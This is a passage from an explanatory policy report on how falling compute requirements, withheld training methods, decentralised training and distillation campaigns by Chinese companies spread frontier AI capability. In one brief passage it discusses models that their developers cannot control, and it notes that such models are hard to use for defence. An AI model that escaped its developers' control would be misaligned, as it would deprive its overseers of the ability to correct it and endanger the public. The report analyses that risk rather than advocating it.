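The study's estimates are least certain for some of the developers whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's developer effect converts to about 10 times the efficiency of small developers, Anthropic's to about 9 and xAI's to about 13, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. The data for OpenAI are compatible with anything from no advantage to more than a hundredfold advantage.

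The compute figures are also uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which would still be most of the gain.

The study also repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates and again found that compute was the main driver. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 is the top model, with a listed training compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. The study calculates compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and the listed figure is consistent with counting all of V3's parameters. Counting only the parameters V3 uses for each token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 18 times less. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a similar figure of 4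 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

With the lower figure and the same β, compute would account for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and V3, and technique, in the broad sense, would account for most of the rest. This is only a rough check, because correcting the data would also change β, but the claim that compute dominates is less secure than the repeated analysis suggests.

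The developer effect isn't a precise measure of secrets either. As the study defines it, the effect includes good datasets, engineering skill, access to stronger "teacher" models, and published techniques that other developers have not adopted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the study's example of efficiency, by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and the compute figure for Minitron is far too small to include the larger model's training. But the equation gives each company one constant advantage for the whole period, so the effect would only partly reflect a secret that a company discovered late.

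Relying on one test seems to be a smaller problem. On a set of hard mathematics questions, compute accounted for 75% of the top model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one, and the spread between one company's models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Technique therefore seems to matter more in mathematics, where developers can aim their training at a narrow skill.

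### Reasoning models

The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

This gap is serious because reasoning models have driven much of the progress since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run.

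In reinforcement learning, a technique can also do something that no amount of extra compute would do. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing recipes, mostly on mathematics problems and with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described each training run with a curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

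The ceiling is the score that the run approaches as compute grows. The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differed in their ceilings as well as in the midpoint and B. A developer can make up for a worse midpoint or B by spending more, but more spending can't lift a run above its recipe's ceiling.

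Many popular adjustments, including penalties for long answers and different ways of averaging over tokens, mainly changed how fast a run improved. ByteDance's team had used both kinds to repair its copy of DeepSeek's experiment. By contrast, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer without this fix could never reach a score of 0.55, however much compute it used, so the fix's value can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. The ceilings are projections from fitted curves, and the gap might be different for larger models or other subjects. The fix came from a published report by MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

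### Barnett's catalogue and independent rediscovery

How soon rivals could rediscover a withheld technique depends partly on the computing resources the experiments require. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, it estimates the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the computing speed of the hardware that ran them.

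Developing these innovations often took very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek later used for V3. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they made an existing calculation faster without changing its result. Testing such an innovation may take many chips, but only for a short time.

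Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under strict limits on compute or hardware. About half would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight Nvidia H100 chips. This suggests that a shortage of compute alone would not stop a university or a modest company from rediscovering many useful techniques.

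Seven of the 36 innovations required more than 10²³ FLOP, including the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced in V2 and kept in V3. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the papers, so the figures leave out failed attempts and, in many cases, the later work that confirmed a technique at large scale. A developer trying to rediscover a technique would have some failed attempts too. The catalogue also contains only published pretraining methods, whereas the dispute is about methods that companies keep secret. If companies are more willing to publish what rivals could easily find, the secret techniques will be harder to rediscover than these 36.

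Past cases of imitation suggest that the lead from a secret breakthrough often lasts months rather than years. Epoch AI notes that several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and cites a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. Similarly, an academic team released RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures, about seven months after Google DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its detailed architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used about half the compute. In both cases, rivals already knew that the approach worked.

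Followers still have to run many experiments. The newsletter Interconnects cites two analyses that put research at about 80% of a developer's compute and the final model at the rest. On those figures, a follower that knew a recipe well enough to skip experiments could make the same model with a fifth of the compute. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis of the two companies' stock-market filings, Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent relatively less on experiments, as one would expect of a company learning from the leaders, but Z.ai did not, and it called the evidence inconclusive.

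### The case that a few secrets are worth a great deal

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that secret methods would soon matter more than a much larger cluster of chips. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that they would be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times its compute. He argued that open models were good at the time because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, and that the gap between the leading laboratories and everyone else would widen now that those laboratories had stopped publishing.

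This estimate depends on how long methods stay secret. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods gives a tenfold advantage, and a four-year lead gives a hundredfold advantage. If rivals learn or rediscover each technique after six months, the advantage is only about 1.8-fold.

The gap that Aschenbrenner predicted has not opened, at least on public benchmarks. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, for example, was close behind the leading models in July 2026. But he made an exception for secrets that leaked, and Chinese developers may also have kept up through distillation, so the small gap doesn't show that the secrets were worthless.

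Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that frontier companies regularly find techniques that multiply the value of their compute, many by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. Four techniques worth 1.2 times each and two worth 2 times each would together be worth about 8 times if their effects multiplied, but they may not. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 gave only 7.9 in combination.

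The most direct recent evidence that secret training methods are valuable comes from Meta. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced a model built with a new pretraining recipe that the company had developed over nine months. After training a series of small models to measure how performance rose with compute, Meta concluded that the new recipe could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Artificial Analysis believed Meta had closed its gap to the frontier in a single release.

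Meta already had plenty of chips and money, so it seems to have lacked mainly the method. The result also fits the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies. But Llama 4 Maverick may have been an inefficient starting point. Meta had also hired many researchers before the release, and outsiders don't know how much of the new recipe came from published papers, the new staff's experience or fresh discoveries. Meta also says Muse Spark was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, though the announcement gives no figure. This suggests the recipe was better than what Meta could have copied from open developers.

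Some of the most valuable secrets may concern data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more than most changes to architecture or training algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han reached a similar view of pretraining after training small models. They caution that data quality might matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

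If a company's main advantage is its data, it could publish its algorithms, as DeepSeek did, and still keep most of its lead.

### Know-how that papers do not convey

The unwritten knowledge of a developer's staff is often tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and could not easily write it down. People can learn it by working alongside the staff, but not by reading the company's papers.

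Even a clear and carefully tested published rule can mislead people who lack this experience. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It favoured larger models too strongly, partly because the researchers had derived it from small ones. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, which increases both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, so a developer that followed the first paper would have wasted much of its compute.

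Wrong settings can cause similar trouble. The same team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with a simple optimizer called SGD in batches of more than 128 examples. Researchers had long believed that SGD was unsuitable for transformers, until other work showed that it came close to the standard optimizer with the right settings. A team that tries a published method with slightly wrong settings may conclude that it doesn't work and give up.

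Reinforcement learning depends even more on this kind of judgement. Khatri and colleagues describe it as "more art than science". They found that some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, and that some choices made training unstable only after several thousand chip-hours. The software that writes the practice answers and the software that updates the model also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This number-precision problem is especially hard to notice because training continues normally, but the score levels off too low.

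Tacit knowledge makes withheld papers less important and the movement of staff more important. Situational Awareness instead describes secrets that are easy to pass on. It compares AI laboratories to trading firms, where an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out the firm's advantage. A secret that simple would also fit in a paper, and withholding the paper would protect it until someone talked or worked it out. The number-precision fix, for example, can be explained in one sentence, though the experience that allowed someone to find it is much harder to pass on.

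Publication can also turn tacit knowledge into written instructions. Khatri and colleagues showed how to fit their curve to the first half of a training run and predict the rest, and they confirmed the prediction on a run of 100,000 chip-hours. Less experienced teams can now use this procedure to judge which methods deserve a large run, a judgment that used to require good instincts or many failed experiments.

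## How falling compute requirements widen the group of possible developers

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. When a laboratory publishes such a method, it also helps developers that could never have paid for the original training run. How many developers it helps, and how soon, depends on how fast the compute requirement falls.

### How the savings compound

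If the requirement falls by the same factor, g, every year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year and the price of compute stayed the same, a capability that costs $500 million to train today would cost $500 million ÷ 3⁴, or about $6 million, after four years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would cost $50,000.

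| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $167 million | $56 million | $6.2 million |
| 6 | $83 million | $14 million | $390,000 |
| 10 | $50 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 60 | $8.3 million | $140,000 | $39 |

The last figure is implausible, which suggests that a rate of 60 could not continue for four years. But the difference between rates of 3 and 10 would change who can take part. Few organisations can spend $500 million on one training run. Many companies, universities and government agencies could find $6 million, and a small group of individuals could find $50,000. Compute also gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year in the long run, which would reduce the $6 million to about $1.2 million over four years.

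The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long secrecy can delay a rival. If a technique cuts the compute requirement by a factor of m, a rival without it reaches the capability ln m ÷ ln g years later. Withholding a technique that halves the requirement delays a rival by about eight months if g is 3, but by less than four months if g is 10. Withholding methods in general would cause a longer delay, because it would lower g for outsiders. If their methods improved only twofold a year, the $500 million run would still cost them $31 million after four years.

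### Why estimates of g range from 3 to 60

Published estimates range from 3 to 60, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). They differ so much partly because they measure different things.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes g about 2.7, not counting gains from better post-training.

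The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several score levels on Artificial Analysis's general index, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with record-low training compute and fitted a line through them. The estimated fall per year ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold. One critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Excluding them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

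Scher's question is the relevant one for proliferation, but the answer reflects other kinds of help as well as training recipes. Some of the later models were trained on the outputs of stronger models, and the figures leave out the compute used to train those stronger models. The result also depends on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest test score fell fiftyfold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

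In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure general capability over a longer period. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single number for each model, much as an examiner might compare students who had sat different but overlapping exams. They then used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay fixed while b rises by 0.297, ln(training compute) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed to reach a given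 capability therefore fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

This result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply g values of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute seemed to help less in that generation, so better methods account for more of the field's progress in the equation. Allowing for this and for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. They also tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not these were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9.

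Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training methods, including post-training, become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The author acknowledges that this guess could change from one day to the next. The essay also gives a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different.

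*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from earlier models also fit later models well. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. If general progress had been very fast, later models should have exceeded the earlier limits on more of the tests.

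A developer working only from published recipes would be safer to plan on compute requirements falling by a factor of 3 to 6 each year than by 10 or more. Even at a factor of 3, they would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years.

### Larger training runs gain more from new methods

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how quickly errors fell as compute grew. In their small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM widened from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Removing four later improvements from the transformer hardly changed how quickly its errors fell with more compute, so those improvements probably save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

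They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the scale of notable models in 2023, and added a published estimate for mixture-of-experts designs. By this calculation, the methods developed from 2012 to 2023 made training about 3,360 times as efficient at that scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data accounted for all but a factor of 2.6 of that gain.

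Those two changes help large runs more than small ones, and together they account for a factor of about 1,309. Because efficiency gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms. Dividing ln 1,309 by ln 3,360 gives 0.88, so by this measure 88% of the gain depended on scale.

The total is much lower for small runs. The middle row below comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an essay by Gundlach, the study's lead researcher.

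| Training compute (FLOP) | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | about 155-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² | about 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

For the smallest runs, better methods helped less than better chips, which the study estimates gave a gain of about 32-fold over ten years. Gundlach's essay supports the middle figure with records from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Efficiency in the contest improved about 1.6-fold a year with the training data held constant, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data.

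The figure for large runs is much less certain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Better data may help small developers more than better model designs do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that, in experiments using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, public datasets improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while published model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

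The study is good evidence that average rates exaggerate what hobbyists and university groups have gained. It is less informative about the firms and governments that might build a frontier system. At the prices DeepSeek assumed for V3, even the largest run in the table would cost about $22,000. A developer with $6 million works at a far larger scale, where it can get the transformer's full advantage.

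Scale still affects such a developer over time. As the training run needed for a fixed capability gets smaller, new methods of this kind save a smaller proportion of its compute. The compute requirement should then fall more slowly, so the formula, which keeps g constant, would underestimate it in later years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a developer whose compute does not grow. It adds that developers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

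### When the leader's advantage protects others

Gains in compute efficiency help rich developers as well as poor ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects. The access effect is that the cost of a given capability falls, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, so the developers that spend the most usually reach new capabilities first.

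Suppose the leader spends $500 million on a run, a follower spends $5 million, and g is 3. The follower reaches the leader's present capability in about 4.2 years. By then the leader's $500 million buys a model that would cost $50 billion with today's methods. A rival with half the leader's budget reaches the leader's present capability in less than eight months.

Leading developers also keep raising their budgets. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, with compute spending growing fourfold a year.

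Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that every developer has equal access to new methods, though they acknowledge that large companies may keep some to themselves. A leading developer that withholds its methods weakens the access effect for outsiders but keeps its own performance effect.

The leader's advantage can protect other people when the danger depends on the relative strength of models. A company with a stronger model might detect and block cyberattacks that use a weaker one, and with more chips it can run more copies for defence. It is also likely to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives it time to warn others and prepare. But some technologies favour the attacker. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that a model that predicts protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The advantage also shrinks if performance reaches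 a ceiling, because followers continue to catch up while the leader can no longer improve.

If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a leading company's advantage gives much less protection. A model that its developer cannot control is no safer because another company has a better one. The better model might help contain it, but Pilz and colleagues note that models that are hard to control are also hard to use for defence. Even if every leading company recognised the danger and refused to deploy such a model, falling costs would eventually allow someone else to build it.

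The leader's advantage still gives the world time. In the example above, the leader's first dangerous model comes about four years before the $5 million follower's. With a g of 10, the gap is two years.

### Chips, energy, experiments and running costs

A developer with a complete training recipe may still lack the compute to use it. Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in September 2026. The project needed a gift of compute from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion parameters per token, so training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 40 times as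 much.

Barnett estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A developer reproducing an older capability needs far fewer. If g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. DeepSeek used nearly three times that much compute for V3, with 2,048 chips and less than two months of pretraining. Fewer than 800 of the same chips could therefore reproduce the capability in the same time. Even if government limits on chip sales keep a country from the frontier, it may still be able to reproduce capabilities that leading developers reached a few years earlier.

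More efficient training runs also use less electricity, so power shortages mainly hold back developers trying to match the current leaders. In 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts.

If experiments take 80% of a developer's compute, as in the estimates above, the whole project behind the $6 million run costs about $31 million. A detailed recipe is especially useful for methods that work only at scale, because small experiments can make these methods look worthless. Many innovations also look good in small tests but fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 (cited by Epoch AI).

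Running a finished model is a much lower barrier than training one. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. This rate also reflects better hardware and competition between sellers, so it is not an estimate of g. Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A developer that uses as little training compute as possible may therefore end up with a model that needs more compute to run, and be able to run fewer copies of it.

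### Training across separate sites

Large training runs have usually used a single data centre, because the chips must exchange a lot of data very quickly. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe two ways of spreading a run over several places. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates distant data centres. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator, though no project had fully achieved this when they wrote.

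Training a model across several sites usually relies on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. The ordinary method does this after every batch of examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over the internet would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site take many training steps before it communicates, and some also compress the updates. These methods often cut communication by a factor of 500. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the sites combined their copies only once every 38 minutes.

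Decentralised runs have grown quickly but remain far from the frontier. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research described its run for Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, as the largest up to that time. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute in the largest companies' runs. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls it the largest decentralised pretraining run completed by then, and compares its score of 67.1 on a broad knowledge test to that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The model's page on Hugging Face lists a minimum of eight Nvidia B200 chips, or the equivalent, for each participant, far more than a home computer has.

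Companies that were already at the frontier carried out the largest known training runs across separate sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

Distributed training lets a developer spread chips across several sites, but it doesn't reduce the total compute. A firm or government could combine several medium-sized data centres for one run, drawing power from several places instead of one. Kryś and colleagues think post-training is particularly well suited to this, because it can work with limited communication between sites. Spreading a run out also makes it harder to detect, which would complicate any treaty that limits training compute. But a developer that lacks chips gains little unless others contribute theirs, and the largest companies can quickly adopt any improvement in these methods.

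## Other ways developers obtain frontier capability without a published recipe

A developer with enough chips can fill a gap in its knowledge without a published recipe by training on the outputs of a rival's model, downloading an open-weight model, buying training data, hiring a rival's staff, or stealing a rival's files. How much publication adds to the spread of capability depends on how well these routes work alone and whether a recipe makes them work better.

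### What distillation transfers

To distill a model through an online service, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest. The original 2015 technique used the probabilities that the stronger "teacher" model gave to every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, so distillation today mostly means making synthetic training data. The most valuable data are the teacher's reasoning steps, which American companies now try to hide.

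Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open Olmo models, estimates in *How distillation is used today* that a typical set of this data contains about a million prompts with good answers. Developers use it before reinforcement learning to give a model a first grasp of a skill. They then spend a long period filtering, generating more data and running reinforcement learning.

The recipient still needs a base model, chips and a working system for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own answers, so a teacher's answers can't replace them, and generating them takes most of that stage's compute. The recipient also doesn't get the safeguards that the teacher's developer built against misuse.

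A published recipe such as DeepSeek's R1 paper can make distillation more productive, because it helps with the stage that distillation leaves out, but it can also replace distillation. Beren (2026) notes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the R1 paper showed how to train a reasoning model without any borrowed examples, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills because paying human experts costs far more. In Beren's view, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks, writing checks that a model cannot cheat, and keeping the training software stable.

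### Evidence of large-scale distillation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said that DeepSeek's stated $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of distilled data. They thought the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

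The advisory details which models each company used. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train V3 and R1, but those two models came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates with the same names, but the list can't show what went into the original versions that made DeepSeek famous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts of exchanges with its Claude models, each usually one request and one answer.

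| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning examples for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning examples, some from customers' requests it secretly forwarded |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Similar to Moonshot |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning reasoning examples it had already collected |
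| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions to make training data |

Interconnects estimated how many tokens these exchanges could contain by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The roughly 16 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though nobody outside Alibaba knows how many of them it trained on. Volume is also a poor measure of benefit, because researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

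Anthropic also found companies using Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and to work on model architecture. SenseTime, another Chinese company, had it write the distillation software and monitor training runs. A developer that does this gets technical help from a rival's model, including help it might otherwise have looked for in a rival's papers.

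The most independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but did not tell companies to use American models.

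At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

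A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Outside analysts are also divided. Just Security says China's apparent efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) supports sanctions on companies that extract data by fraud. However, it attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and predicts that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a field where American laboratories are far ahead, and that its overall benefit is shrinking as reinforcement learning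 contributes more to the final result.

They also disagree about particular models. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. If the agencies are right, some of K3's strength in July 2026 came from the best model Anthropic sold. If Lambert is right, Moonshot came close to the frontier with older or weaker teachers, and its own methods deserve more of the credit.

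Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a writer who visited most of China's leading laboratories, describes distillation as a quick fix for missing data. It argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation most, because laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business, and that losing access to the models they distill from would be a temporary setback. Anthropic's figures don't fit well with the claim that independent companies need it most, since Alibaba, a large technology company, ran by far the biggest campaign. But a company can distill heavily because it is cheap, even if it could manage without it.

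### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence of how much developers depend on distillation is what happens when they lose some access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against it during 2026, and a Reuters report of November 26 described the effect on two companies.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a Reuters report published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

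The same report also covers a separate cause of delay, lost access to chips. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect only on November 19. Z.ai still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but its source said the rule was one reason the launch could slip further, into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips.

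The two causes are partly linked. A company short of chips has more reason to distill, because buying answers from an American model is also a way of renting the compute that produced them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Z.ai's missed date is some evidence that distilled data was hard for the company to replace quickly. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers were available throughout but weren't enough to keep GLM-5.5 on schedule. However, only one anonymous person linked the delay to the safeguards, calling them only part of the cause, and large training projects often run late. Z.ai also kept improving its models by other means. In the same week it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times as large.

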